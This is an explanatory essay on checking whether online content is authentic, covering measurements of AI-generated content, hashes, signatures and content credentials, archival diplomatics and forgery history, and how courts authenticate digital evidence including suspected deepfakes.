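# Where to verify authenticity online: account, device or content

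## What authenticity means online and how it can be checked

An authentic document, photograph or recording is what it purports to be. Archivists and courts developed ways to test this for paper. Generative AI has made the test harder online, because convincing text, pictures and video now cost almost nothing to produce. Suppose an account in the name of a local resident posts a video of a bridge falling, with the caption "I was standing right here". A viewer who asks whether the video is authentic might want to know whether that account really posted it, whether a person or a program runs the account, whether a camera recorded the scene, whether somebody has changed the file, whether AI made any of it, or whether the bridge fell.

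Specialists disagree about which of these the word "authentic" covers. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), contrasts authentic media with AI-generated media, so "authentic" means roughly "from a camera or microphone". *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for content that truthfully represents events. In diplomatics, the critical study of documents, an authentic document has the identity it appears to have and has kept its integrity, though its contents may be false. It is easier to consider seven claims separately than to ask whether something is authentic.

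| Claim | Statement | For the bridge video |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A named account or organisation issued the item | The resident's account posted it |
| Personhood | A human being controls the account | A person runs the account |
| Capture | A physical sensor recorded the item | A phone filmed the scene |
| Integrity | The item has not changed since it was signed | The file is the one the phone signed |
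| AI-processing | A particular AI system generated or altered the item | A named video generator made it |
| No-AI | Nobody used AI in making the item | No AI touched it at any stage |
| Truth | The item shows or says what really happened | This bridge fell, as the caption implies |

Evidence for one claim rarely supports another. Real footage of a different bridge, filmed in 2019 and reposted with the new caption, satisfies the capture claim and may satisfy the integrity and no-AI claims, but it fails the truth claim. Deception often involves no AI imagery. In October 2025, fact-checkers annotated posts from six platforms for Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. They found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok, 19% of those on YouTube and 2.6% of those on Instagram. Labelling every AI-generated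 image and video would therefore have left most of the misinformation in that sample unmarked.

AI-made content can also be accurate. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) had people fact-check claims from web pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. They found no significant correlation between a month's share of AI text and its share of false claims. With only a few dozen monthly data points, this is a weak test. It does not prove that AI text is as accurate as human text, but it gives no support for assuming that AI-made text is false.

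Any of the other claims can just as easily be true when another is false. A script that posts pictures from a river authority's webcam fails the personhood claim but can satisfy the capture and truth claims. A real person with a well-established account can post a generated video. The integrity claim covers only the time since signing, so a file that someone doctored before it was signed still passes. Many phones use AI to sharpen or brighten a picture as they take it, which makes the no-AI claim false even though the capture claim is true.

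One pair of claims is logically linked, because if the AI-processing claim is true, the no-AI claim is false. But disproving the AI-processing claim does not prove the no-AI claim, since a viewer who rules out one video generator has not ruled out the others.

### How much online content AI makes

Looking closely at an image is a weak way to check whether it is authentic. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell real photographs from images made with the generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Pavão chose difficult images, so people may do better on ordinary pictures.

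Most measurements of AI's share therefore rest on AI detectors, software that estimates from style or statistical traces whether AI made an item. Detectors make two kinds of error. The false positive rate (FP) is the share of human-made items that a detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate (FN) is the share of AI-made items that it misses. If p is the true share of AI items in a collection, the share that the detector flags is

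f = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP,

and a researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards to

p = (f − FP) / (1 − FN − FP).

The error rates of AI-text detectors are hard to know. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful recent attempt to measure them in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They treated every flag on a snapshot from before 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, as a false positive. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, was set to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. On the old web pages it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, so its raw flags can't be taken at face value. On test material it missed about 27% of fully AI-generated English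 text and about 64% of AI text in other languages.

After correcting for both kinds of error, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The figure varies a great deal by type of page:

- 32.8% of English-only pages, against 17.0% of pages with no English
- 29.5% of .com pages, against about 6% of .edu and .gov pages
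- 27.5% of pages on the sites that attract the fewest important links, against 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites

The language gap is the least well supported of these, because the non-English error rate comes from a single test collection that covers few languages and uses text from 2023-era AI models.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same archive and the same open Pangram model, but found significant signs of AI authorship in only 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure for English. Pew did not correct its figure for detection errors, but this explains only a little of the gap. With the roughly 1% of false positives that Pew saw on older pages and the 27% of misses from the other study, the formula turns 10% into about 13%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from choices such as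 the score at which a page counts as AI-written, the minimum page length (500 characters for Visokay and colleagues) and the weighting of the sample. If such choices can move the answer from a tenth to a third, the narrow credible interval around 24% probably understates the uncertainty.

These figures also count old pages, while people asking about "content online today" usually mean new ones. Dolezal and colleagues used samples from the Internet Archive to estimate that roughly 35% of newly published English websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew's figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is also 35%, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. The highest estimate comes from the marketing firm Graphite. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, it ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and classed 49.9% of those from the first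 quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-generated, a share that had barely changed since early 2025. Graphite estimated each detector's false positive rate at below 2% using articles published before ChatGPT's release, and its average false negative rate at below 2% using AI articles that Graphite had generated. It did not test AI drafts that a person had then rewritten, which are probably common.

Search Engine Journal attributes most of the disagreement to differences in the samples. Graphite kept only pages with article markup, while Pew also scored forums, home pages and category pages. All four studies rely on Pangram's models to some degree, so their agreement on a steep rise since 2022 is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's commercial and open models tend to miss the same texts, so they left the commercial one out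 of their estimate.

The share of text written by AI varies even more across social platforms. The Decoder reports that, according to Pangram's own data, AI wrote 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words between April and June 2026, and 3% of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words. According to PPC Land, the sample was about a million posts seen by users of Pangram's browser extension who had opted in to sharing their results, and their feeds are unlikely to be typical.

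There is less evidence for video. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) explain in *TubeStats and TokStats* that YouTube and TikTok give researchers no adequate way to draw a representative sample, so most studies find videos through recommendations or keyword searches, which favour popular posts. Zheng and colleagues instead generate random video addresses until they find real ones, but their YouTube dashboard charts features such as language, length and views, not AI involvement.

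The remaining counts are partial. For Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, staff at the company, which sells video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and judged 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) to be "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI output. On YouTube Shorts, they judged 104 of 500 videos to be slop. On TikTok's topic pages, the share ranged from 57.4% for children's videos to 1.3% for fashion. These figures rest on one account per platform and one company's judgement by eye, and they may have missed polished AI video because staff counted only slop.

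Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, annotated 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube more systematically, and at least two people judged each post. Their sample cannot be used to estimate the overall share of AI content either, because they searched for risky topics such as "war" and "flood", and a fifth of the posts came from searches for terms like "deepfake". Their definition also included computer graphics and game footage. They cite a June 2025 audit that found AI-generated content in about a quarter of top search results for ordinary hashtags on Instagram and TikTok.

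None of the broad measurements comes near the 90% that Europol forecast for 2026 in a 2022 report, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The premise that most content is AI-made is about right for new English articles, where the best guess is half, and for what TikTok showed one new user. It is wrong for government and university pages and for fashion videos. There is too little evidence to judge images and video across the whole web, and Dolezal and colleagues call such studies urgently needed.

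### Hashes, signatures, certificates, metadata and watermarks

A detector relies on unintentional traces in an item. The other tools rely on information that a person, device or program computed from the item or added to it.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice construct a second file to match a given hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, because a platform that compresses the bridge video on upload changes its hash even though viewers still see the same bridge fall. Young and colleagues also discuss "soft" hashes, or fingerprints, which change only slightly when a picture changes slightly, but they do not consider these reliable enough for high-confidence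 checks.

A digital signature ties a file's hash to a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone may have the matching public key. To sign a file m, the signer's software computes the hash H(m) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature s. A verifier computes the hash of the file as received and uses the public key to test whether s is valid for that hash. The test fails if the file has changed or if a different private key produced s. A successful test supports the integrity claim and shows that whoever controls the private key signed the file, but it doesn't show who that is.

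A certificate is a record, signed by a certification authority, that a public key belongs to a particular newspaper, company or camera. A certification authority is an organisation that verifiers have decided to trust. If a thief copies the private key, or a device signs things it should not, the authority can revoke the certificate, which means declaring it void before its expiry date. Revocation protects only verifiers who check whether the certificate has been revoked.

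Golaszewski and colleagues describe how Adam Horshack showed a way to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. The mathematics worked, and nobody needed to alter the image after the camera signed it, so the integrity claim could hold even though the capture claim, which is what people want from a camera's signature, was false. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool, Adobe Inspect, still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

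Metadata is information that travels with a file, such as the time, the place, the camera model or the editing software. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed metadata records, known publicly as Content Credentials. Changing the signed part of a record breaks the signature. But deleting the whole record is easy, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that social platforms commonly strip such signals from uploads. Even an intact record is only as trustworthy as its signer, and Young and colleagues stress that valid provenance does not prove that the content is true.

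A watermark is a hidden pattern in the pixels, sound or word choice, which a detector with the right key can find. Because the pattern is in the content, it can survive the loss of metadata. Detectors have false positives and false negatives, and paraphrasing can defeat a watermark in text.

Schemes that use these tools work at three layers. An account-level scheme checks who controls the account or organisation that publishes an item. A device-level scheme checks that a particular camera, phone or recorder captured it. A content-level scheme checks the item itself, through signed metadata, a watermark or an AI detector.

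## How diplomatics separates authorship, form and transmission

Land, titles and church privileges depended on documents long before digital signatures existed, so people had to check them. Diplomatics grew out of disputes over whether such documents were genuine.

The archival scholar Luciana Duranti explains in *Diplomatics* (1989) that ancient law tied a document's authenticity to where it was kept. People trusted documents kept in temples, treasuries or public archives, so forgers began to deposit forgeries there. Justinian's law code introduced rules for recognising forgeries, but they covered only contemporary documents, and many political and religious claims rested on much older ones.

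In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck published general principles for judging old parchments. According to Duranti, van Papenbroeck wrongly rejected a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I, and the mistake discredited all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had lived there, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, the founding work of diplomatics.

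Mabillon examined about 200 documents, comparing their material, ink, script, language, formulas, signatures and seals. He used these comparisons to work out the correct form of a genuine document for a particular time and place, as Heather MacNeil (2004) describes in *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry*. A critic could then compare a doubtful charter with that standard. This method works only where an office had steady habits and enough undisputed documents survive to show them.

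### A forged charter

In the winter of 1358/59, Duke Rudolf IV of Austria had his chancellery (his writing office) produce five documents, purportedly from 1058, 1156, 1228, 1245 and 1283. The Kunsthistorisches Museum in Vienna, which has studied them closely, calls them the Privilegium maius complex. Rudolf wanted a higher rank for his family. *Forgery à la Habsburg* explains that the family had no place among the seven princes who elected the German king.

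The main forgery carries the name of Emperor Frederick I Barbarossa and the date 1156. Frederick did issue a charter that year, which made Austria a duchy. Rudolf's chancellery reworked it and added new privileges, including the title of archduke-palatine. A diplomatist can analyse the forgery in three steps.

- **Authorship.** The charter names Frederick as its author, but Rudolf had it made two centuries later.
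- **Form.** According to *Rudolf the forger*, Rudolf moved the imperial seal from the genuine charter to the forged one and ordered the genuine one destroyed. Anyone who checked only the seal would have accepted the forgery.
- **Transmission.** Rudolf did not show the emperor of his own day, Charles IV, the forgeries themselves. He presented a vidimus (Latin for "we have seen"), a copy that bishops and abbots had certified with their seals. The Kunsthistorisches Museum's *Fake Facts* points out that the vidimus is genuine, and that Rudolf mixed four authentic documents in with the forgeries.

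The seal trick closely resembles the Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated image, because in both cases a genuine mark of authority was attached to a fake. The bishops' seals had a different weakness, since they could show only that the copy matched what the bishops had seen.

Charles IV did not confirm the main charter, which, according to German History in Documents and Images, describes an event that never took place. The Italian humanist Petrarch also proved that privileges Caesar and Nero had supposedly granted Austria were forgeries.

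Laboratory work can add evidence about form, but that evidence needs interpretation. On one charter in the group, the Kunsthistorisches Museum found lead in the ink of the initial letters but not in the ink of the main text. This suggests that a second scribe added the initials, but two scribes could just as well have worked on a genuine charter.

### The persons behind a document

Between 1989 and 1992, Duranti adapted this method to modern records. She defines diplomatics as the study of how documents come into being, what form they take and how they are transmitted, and of how they relate to their creator and to the facts in them.

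Duranti argues in the third part of *Diplomatics* (1990) that every document needs an author, an addressee and a writer, though one person may fill more than one of these roles. Digital records also have an originator, and archivists identify a creator as well. Suppose a town council publishes a statement on social media about a fallen bridge.

| Person | Definition | For the council's statement |
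|---|---|---|
| Author | Has the authority to issue the document, or has it issued in their name | The council |
| Addressee | The person or group for whom the author intends it | The public |
| Writer | Has the authority and capacity to put the content into words | The press officer |
| Originator | Holds the account or address that generated or sent it | Whoever holds the council's account |
| Creator | Keeps the document among its own records | The council |

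To an archivist, the "creator" of an item is the person or body whose records include it, whereas on a video platform the word means the person who makes the videos.

Duranti tests each role by competence, the authority and capacity to act, and responsibility, the obligation to answer for the act. In one of her examples, a letters patent for Lower Canada, George III was the author although he was overseas. The writer was Alured Clarke, the lieutenant-governor, who signed where the king would have signed. George Pownall countersigned to confirm that the document had the right form and had followed the right procedure.

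### Form and states of transmission

Form is everything about a document apart from the particular people, places and subjects it concerns. The fifth part of Duranti's *Diplomatics* (1991) divides form into extrinsic elements, which a critic can examine without reading the text, and intrinsic elements, which organise the message. The extrinsic elements are the medium, script, language, special signs, seals and annotations. Duranti counts software as part of the script because it determines layout and can be evidence of where a document came from.

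The intrinsic elements fall into three sections. The protocol opens the document with the persons, date and subject. The text contains the action and the reasons for it. The eschatocol closes the document, usually with signatures. Duranti demonstrates this on a 1980 letter in which the Piscataway Indian Nation asked an archive in Rome for copies of a catechism, grammar and dictionary in its language. She marks off the protocol (letterhead, date and address), the text (background and request) and the eschatocol (closing wish and signature). She then identifies the persons (the Nation as author, Chief Billy Redwing Tayac as writer) and classifies the act as a request for information.

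A social media post has roughly this structure, with a name and time at the top, a message in the middle and platform labels as annotations, but it usually has no signature at the end. Duranti (1999), in *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records*, observes the same change in email, where the name in the header serves as the signature. She classes a digital signature as a seal because it proves where a record came from and reveals unauthorised changes.

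Transmission concerns whether a document is a draft, an original or a copy. An original is the first version that is complete and able to have its intended effect. For example, Duranti treats the first print of a photograph as the original because the earlier negative is incomplete. The online examples below are rough equivalents.

| State | Meaning | Online example |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A provisional version, open to correction | An unpublished cut of a video |
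| Original | The first complete and effective version | The video as first published |
| Copy in the form of the original | An identical version issued later | The same file, posted again by the same account |
| Imitative copy | Reproduces content and appearance, but recognisably a copy | A screenshot presented as a screenshot |
| Pseudo-original | Imitates an original in order to deceive | A cloned post under a lookalike account name |
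| Simple copy | Reproduces the content alone | The caption, pasted into a message |
| Authentic copy | Certified by an authorised official | An archive's certified capture of the post |

A certified copy of a forgery can itself be authentic, as Rudolf's vidimus was, but the certification does not make the forgery genuine. Duranti (2022), in *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, raises the same problem with blockchains, which are shared ledgers that store hashes of records. If someone registers a forgery on a blockchain, the blockchain will show only that the forgery has not changed since then.

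She also argues that digital systems hold no originals. A computer stores the parts of an email separately and reassembles them each time somebody opens it, so every viewing produces a new copy. She therefore distinguishes the stored record (the data in the system) from the manifested record (what a person sees). On this view, asking for "the original" of the bridge video is often unhelpful, and a viewer does better to ask which stored file a copy came from and what changed between the two.

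### Authentic, reliable, accurate and true

A reliable document is trustworthy as a statement of fact. Duranti (1999) says reliability depends on how complete the document's form is and how well its creation was controlled. Authenticity depends on the document's form, its state of transmission and how it has been kept since. Accuracy is narrower and means that particular details, such as dates and measurements, are correct. An engineer's report on a bridge can be authentic and generally reliable but still contain a mistyped date.

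A Canadian inquiry into the deployment of troops to Somalia shows how much reliability depends on procedure. In 1996 the commissioners examined military message logs and found blank entries and missing or duplicate serial numbers. Investigators found no evidence of tampering, but they could not rule it out, because the operations centre had no standard procedures for the log, no effective security and no system audits. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record.

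In her 1989 article, Duranti also separated three kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a public authority has vouched for it. It is diplomatically authentic if it follows the practice of its stated time and place and the right person signed it. It is historically authentic if its contents are true. Her examples show that a document can be authentic in one sense but not in another.

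| Document | Legal | Diplomatic | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papal brief that lacks the formula about the fisherman's ring | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Properly issued certificate with false information | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Truthful private contract that no official has attested | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Charter that owners remade after a fire, with a counterfeit seal and true contents | Fail | Fail | Pass |

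A fake screenshot that accurately reproduces a deleted post is a modern counterpart to the remade charter. The screenshot is false as a document, although the person it names did write those words.

Historical authenticity is close to the truth claim, and archivists are careful not to promise it. Murray and Sternfeld (2026) wrote *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* for a group of libraries, archives and museums led by the Library of Congress. They leave judging the truth of a source's contents to researchers and subject experts.

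In 1989, Duranti called a document "authentic" if it had all the right formal features and "genuine" if it was what it claimed to be. By these definitions, a perfect imitation of a council press release would be authentic but not genuine. Later work dropped the distinction and used "authentic" to mean what she had called "genuine".

### When an archive may presume a digital record authentic

Archivists and courts traditionally presumed that a record was authentic if an organisation had relied on it in its ordinary business. Even a forgery could therefore count as an authentic record of the organisation's business if the organisation had relied on it. Duranti (2002) argues that reliance and unbroken custody are no longer enough to presume that electronic records are authentic, because people can alter them so easily.

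InterPARES, an international research project that Duranti has directed since 1999, set out what more an archive needs. InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. Identity consists of the attributes that distinguish one record from all others:

- the names of the author, writer, originator and addressee
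- the action or matter that the record concerns
- the dates on which people made, sent, received and filed it
- its links to other records of the same activity
- any attachments

Integrity means that the record is complete and uncorrupted in its essential respects. This is a looser test than a hash check. A plain-text copy of an email can keep its integrity if it preserves the message, names and date, even though the file's bits have changed. A map must also keep its colours and other visual features.

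The archive first looks for evidence that these attributes are firmly attached to the record. It then checks whether the organisation controlled who could create, change or delete records, protected them from loss and corruption, set standard forms and rules for authenticating records, and identified which copy was authoritative. The more of these benchmark requirements the organisation has met, and the more fully, the stronger the presumption of authenticity.

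If the presumption of authenticity is weak, the archive has to verify the record. It can compare the record with copies or backups held elsewhere, study audit trails (automatic logs of who did what), commission forensic analysis or ask a trusted third party to testify. Once the archive takes charge of the record, it must meet all of a further set of baseline requirements, including unbroken custody and documented copying, before it can certify its copies.

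The bridge video gives a viewer little basis for presuming it authentic. The viewer can see an account name and a posting time, which are some evidence of the originator and the date of transmission, but usually can't see whether somebody else made the video, what the platform changed on upload, or who could have edited the post. These gaps don't make the video false, but the viewer would have to verify it.

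### Whether an AI model can be the writer

One of Duranti's examples seems to support calling the person the author of AI-assisted text and the model the writer. If Duranti asks a colleague to answer her letters while she is away and gives general directions about the content, she is the author and the colleague is the writer. A chatbot that turns a two-line prompt into a letter does much the same job as the colleague.

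Under Duranti's definitions, however, the model does not qualify as a writer, because a writer must be a person in the legal sense, with rights and duties, and must have authority over the wording. She excludes even clerks and secretaries who lack that authority. She treats software as an instrument, and says of a letter written in a word processor that "the author of the letter is not WordPerfect".

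Her original argument is weaker for generative AI than it was for word processors. She reasoned that electronic systems embody human choices. For example, a spreadsheet calculates the tax on a sale by rules its designer supplied. But nobody chooses the individual sentences a language model produces. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, accepts that the autonomy and opacity of AI systems challenge the idea that a computer is only a tool. She still concludes that, under existing frameworks, AI systems are not authors responsible for the actions that records document, and that this would change only if legislation made them legal persons.

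That conclusion holds regardless of who or what chose the words, because it depends on who can answer for the document. Loosely calling a model a "writer" is harmless. Strictly, a person who publishes a model's output under their own name is both author and writer, and the model is an instrument used to produce the document.

Authorship is harder to assign when an AI agent posts from a company's account and nobody reads the posts. In Duranti's discussion of Charles II, the king was the author of everything that officials did in his name and by his command, although he did not know about many of those acts and opposed some of them. By the same reasoning, a company is the author of what its authorised agent posts, but this doesn't establish whether any employee saw a post beforehand.

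Knowing the author therefore doesn't show whether AI was involved, so archivists who want to record that need a separate entry. Duranti (2025) recommends paradata, information about the procedures, tools and people that produced a record. For an AI system, it could include the model and its version, the training data and the logs. Murray and Sternfeld ask how archivists should record a model as a possible creator or modifier, and note that an exact output often can't be recreated. Paradata can therefore support a claim that AI processed a record, but often nobody can check the claim by running the model again.

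Suppose the resident from the bridge example asks a video generator for footage of a collapse and posts the result as their own recording. The resident is the author and holds the account, but misrepresents the video's genesis by presenting it as camera footage. If a thief takes over the account and posts the same video, the authorship is false as well. The resident is still the originator, because the platform assigned them the account, but they did not issue the post.

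### Why the categories do not match the three layers

Account checks don't settle authorship, device checks don't settle form, and content checks don't settle transmission, as the following comparison shows.

| | Account | Device | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Good evidence of the originator, weaker evidence of the author | Identifies a machine, but not who held it | May include signed names |
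| Genesis | Almost none | Evidence that a sensor recorded the item | May include a signed editing history or a generator's watermark |
| Form | Profile name and layout of the post | File format and the device's signature | The words, pixels, sound and metadata |
| Transmission | Time of posting | A starting point for later comparison | Recorded changes, if the record survives |

Of the account, device and content, the device most clearly fails to match diplomatics' categories. A camera is not an author, because it has no authority and can't be held responsible for anything. Like a pen or a chancellery's equipment, it belongs to the genesis, or making, of the document, although it leaves traces in the form. A camera signature can therefore be valid even if the camera was stolen or the caption is false.

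The content layer spans all four rows. A Content Credential, the signed record that C2PA defines, can name a person, describe how someone made the file, seal it and list later edits. A verifier has to judge each of these separately, and may have good reason to trust one and no reason to trust another.

Much of a file's transmission happens outside the account, device and content layers. After an account posts a file, the platform compresses it and often strips its metadata, and other users download, crop and repost it. An account check on the first post does not cover those later copies.

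### Whether the method works for social media

Diplomatics developed from the study of chancelleries that followed written rules for centuries. Most people who post online have no such rules, and Duranti conceded in 1989 that studying form may reveal little about an amateur photograph or a mother's message. According to InterPARES, a record also needs a fixed form, stable content, links to related records, an identifiable context, an action that it takes part in or supports, and at least three persons. A user can edit a post, a platform can change its layout, and often nobody files the post with related records. The lack of a named addressee is less of a problem, since old charters were also addressed to "all to whom these presents shall come".

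MacNeil's criticism carries particular weight because she chaired the InterPARES task force on authenticity. Her team compared an ideal model of an electronic record with 22 working systems, mostly databases and document management systems in organisations. Only 12 contained records in the diplomatic sense. After two rounds of case studies turned up many systems that did not fit the model, the researchers changed their selection criteria to favour systems likely to contain records. MacNeil objects that they should have changed the model instead. Because of the new criteria, 12 out of 22 probably overstates how well the model fits ordinary systems.

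The team expected elements of form to help establish authenticity, as they do on paper, but could draw no conclusions from them that applied beyond the institution that had produced the records. The organisations relied mostly on passwords and other access controls, audit trails and backups.

MacNeil also notes that a critic needs context to interpret a record, but context has no natural limit, so any checklist leaves something out. The InterPARES model included "technological context" as a heading but didn't break it down as far as audit trails, and the researchers learned little about how organisations used audit trails. For a post, the relevant context might include the account's earlier behaviour, the thread the post replied to or a joke that only the account's followers would recognise.

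Defenders of the method reply that it can change. Duranti (2004) calls diplomatics a "live science" that can be renewed without losing its foundations. Delmas, in *Manifesto for a Contemporary Diplomatics* (1996), likewise proposes new approaches to its traditional categories. In her 2022 lecture, Duranti says the authenticity of a digital record is always inferred from outside evidence, such as metadata, access policies and system integrity, and she no longer expects to prove it from the face of the record. Her distinction between stored and manifested records also helps with posts that look different on different screens.

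MacNeil would keep the model as a tool for comparison but rebuild it from case studies, much as Mabillon started from documents. She credits it with exposing weaknesses, such as systems that never listed a record's author or addressee.

These replies only partly answer the objection. Duranti's 2025 lecture describes a study of a digital twin (a continually updated virtual model) of buildings at Carleton University in Canada. The researchers found that many of its interactive records were too dynamic to preserve as they were, and that nobody was in charge of the whole twin. Social platforms raise similar difficulties on a much larger scale.

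Form is the part of the method that has weakened most, because AI can easily imitate an organisation's layout and house style. Duranti warned in 1989 that the correct form of a computer printout gives no reasonable expectation that it is genuine. She wrote that someone has to examine how the printout was made to establish that. The questions about persons and transmission apply even to a post with no fixed form, because somebody controls the account and the copy on a viewer's screen came from an earlier file.

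## Chain of custody and how courts authenticate digital evidence

Archivists can often presume that a record is authentic because they know how an organisation made and kept it, but a judge usually receives a file from a party with a stake in the outcome. Duranti (2009), in *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics*, notes that courts once used diplomatists much as they now use forensic scientists. She proposes combining diplomatics with digital forensics, the collection and analysis of digital evidence for legal purposes, into a new field called digital records forensics.

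Diplomatics would contribute its detailed account of what identifies a record. Digital forensics would contribute its methods for extracting data without altering it, and its rule that examiners document every action so that others can repeat the work. Both fields already depend on a chain of custody, which documents who held an item, when, and what they did to it. According to Duranti, diplomatics treats an unbroken chain of responsible custody as assurance of a record's integrity until somebody proves otherwise.

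### Following a file from collection to the courtroom

Suppose a court has to decide who should pay for the fallen bridge, and the resident gives an investigator the phone that holds the video. Procedures differ between police forces and laboratories, but they generally go like this:

1. The investigator records who handed over the phone, when, where and under what legal authority, and cuts it off from networks so that nobody can erase it remotely.
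2. An examiner copies the data and computes hashes. With a removable drive, the examiner can hash the whole drive and the copy and compare them. A running phone keeps changing its own storage, so the hashes of individual files, such as the video, are more useful.
3. The custodian seals the phone, locks away a master copy and keeps the hashes somewhere else. Anyone who could replace both the file and its recorded hash could hide a change.
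4. Everyone who opens or moves the evidence enters their name, the time and the reason in a log.
5. Analysts work on copies and check each copy's hash against the master. If they convert the video to another format or blur a bystander's face, they describe the edit and keep the earlier version.
6. Before the hearing, the examiner checks the hash again, and a witness or a written certificate explains the file's history to the court.

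An unbroken chain proves that the exhibit is the item the investigator collected, but not that the item was genuine when it was collected. If the resident generated the video on Monday and handed over the phone on Thursday, every hash will still match and the log will be in order. Duranti notes that digital forensics and diplomatics agree that authenticity implies integrity, but not the reverse.

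*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI. Careful handling after the government received the material would not have exposed the fabrication.

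An examiner needs other evidence to learn what happened to a file before it was collected. *Detecting Deep Fakes* (Ball, 2026) describes metadata as a chain of custody embedded in the file, but this comparison is generous because the person under suspicion may have had full control of the metadata. Records that somebody else holds, such as a phone network's location logs, are harder for that person to forge.

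An investigator who has only the social media post can save the page, note the time and hash the download, but that hash won't match the file on the phone because the platform compresses uploads. FindLaw therefore advises lawyers to keep original devices and files and not to rely on compressed screenshots.

### What US courts require before a jury sees a file

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party says it is. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the item authentic, and testimony from someone familiar with the item is usually enough. When lawyers say a court has "authenticated" a video, they often mean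 only that the video has passed this test.

The test also depends on what the party claims. A party that offers the bridge video as footage of the collapse has to support the capture claim and show that the video is of the right bridge. If it offers the same file as an example of the resident's fakes, it has to support the publication and AI-processing claims.

Courts usually treat gaps in custody as affecting the weight of evidence (how far the jury should believe it) rather than its admissibility (whether the jury may consider it). HaystackID's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* describes a dispute over Ring camera footage with missing sections. Most of the judges accepted the footage because it matched eyewitness accounts of the vehicles, the fire and the arrival of the police. The defendants suggested that a relative had tampered with it, but the majority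 thought this improbable because the gaps were random.

When nobody saw what a camera recorded, a court can admit the recording under the "silent witness" theory if there is evidence that the process that made it was reliable. Delfino's *Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence* explains that this theory relaxes the chain-of-custody requirements, though many courts still want evidence that nobody altered the recording.

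Two other rules let a written certificate replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records produced by an electronic process, such as server logs, if a qualified person certifies that the process gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that the copy matches the source, normally by comparing hashes. A party using either rule must notify its opponent, who can still object.

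A 902(14) certificate covers only the copying, so a perfect copy of an AI-generated video qualifies. A 902(13) certificate covers how a system produced a record, but Furman's report stresses that the certificate does not assure that the record is reliable.

### Disputes over suspected deepfakes

In *State v. Amyda* (2026), prosecutors in Iowa had almost no custody evidence. A woman had received a video of somebody sexually abusing her while she slept, and the police could not find the device that recorded it or establish the file's digital history. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defendant argued that AI could have fabricated the video, but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated it. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Iowa Supreme Court held that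 the woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video, and affirmed the conviction.

In the California housing case *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted video that purported to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repeating expressions. She concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes and dismissed their case as a penalty. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI without proving it, and she refused.

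Better generators will leave fewer flaws of this kind. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents an article arguing that the evidence rules rest on the unstated premise that people can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough, or at least recognise when they can't. Pavão's participants did little better than guessing, which gives some reason to doubt that premise. The court in *Amyda* had stronger evidence than the video's general realism, because the video matched private details that the victim knew. A forger with pictures of the room and the tattoo might have reproduced those details, but nobody produced evidence that this had happened.

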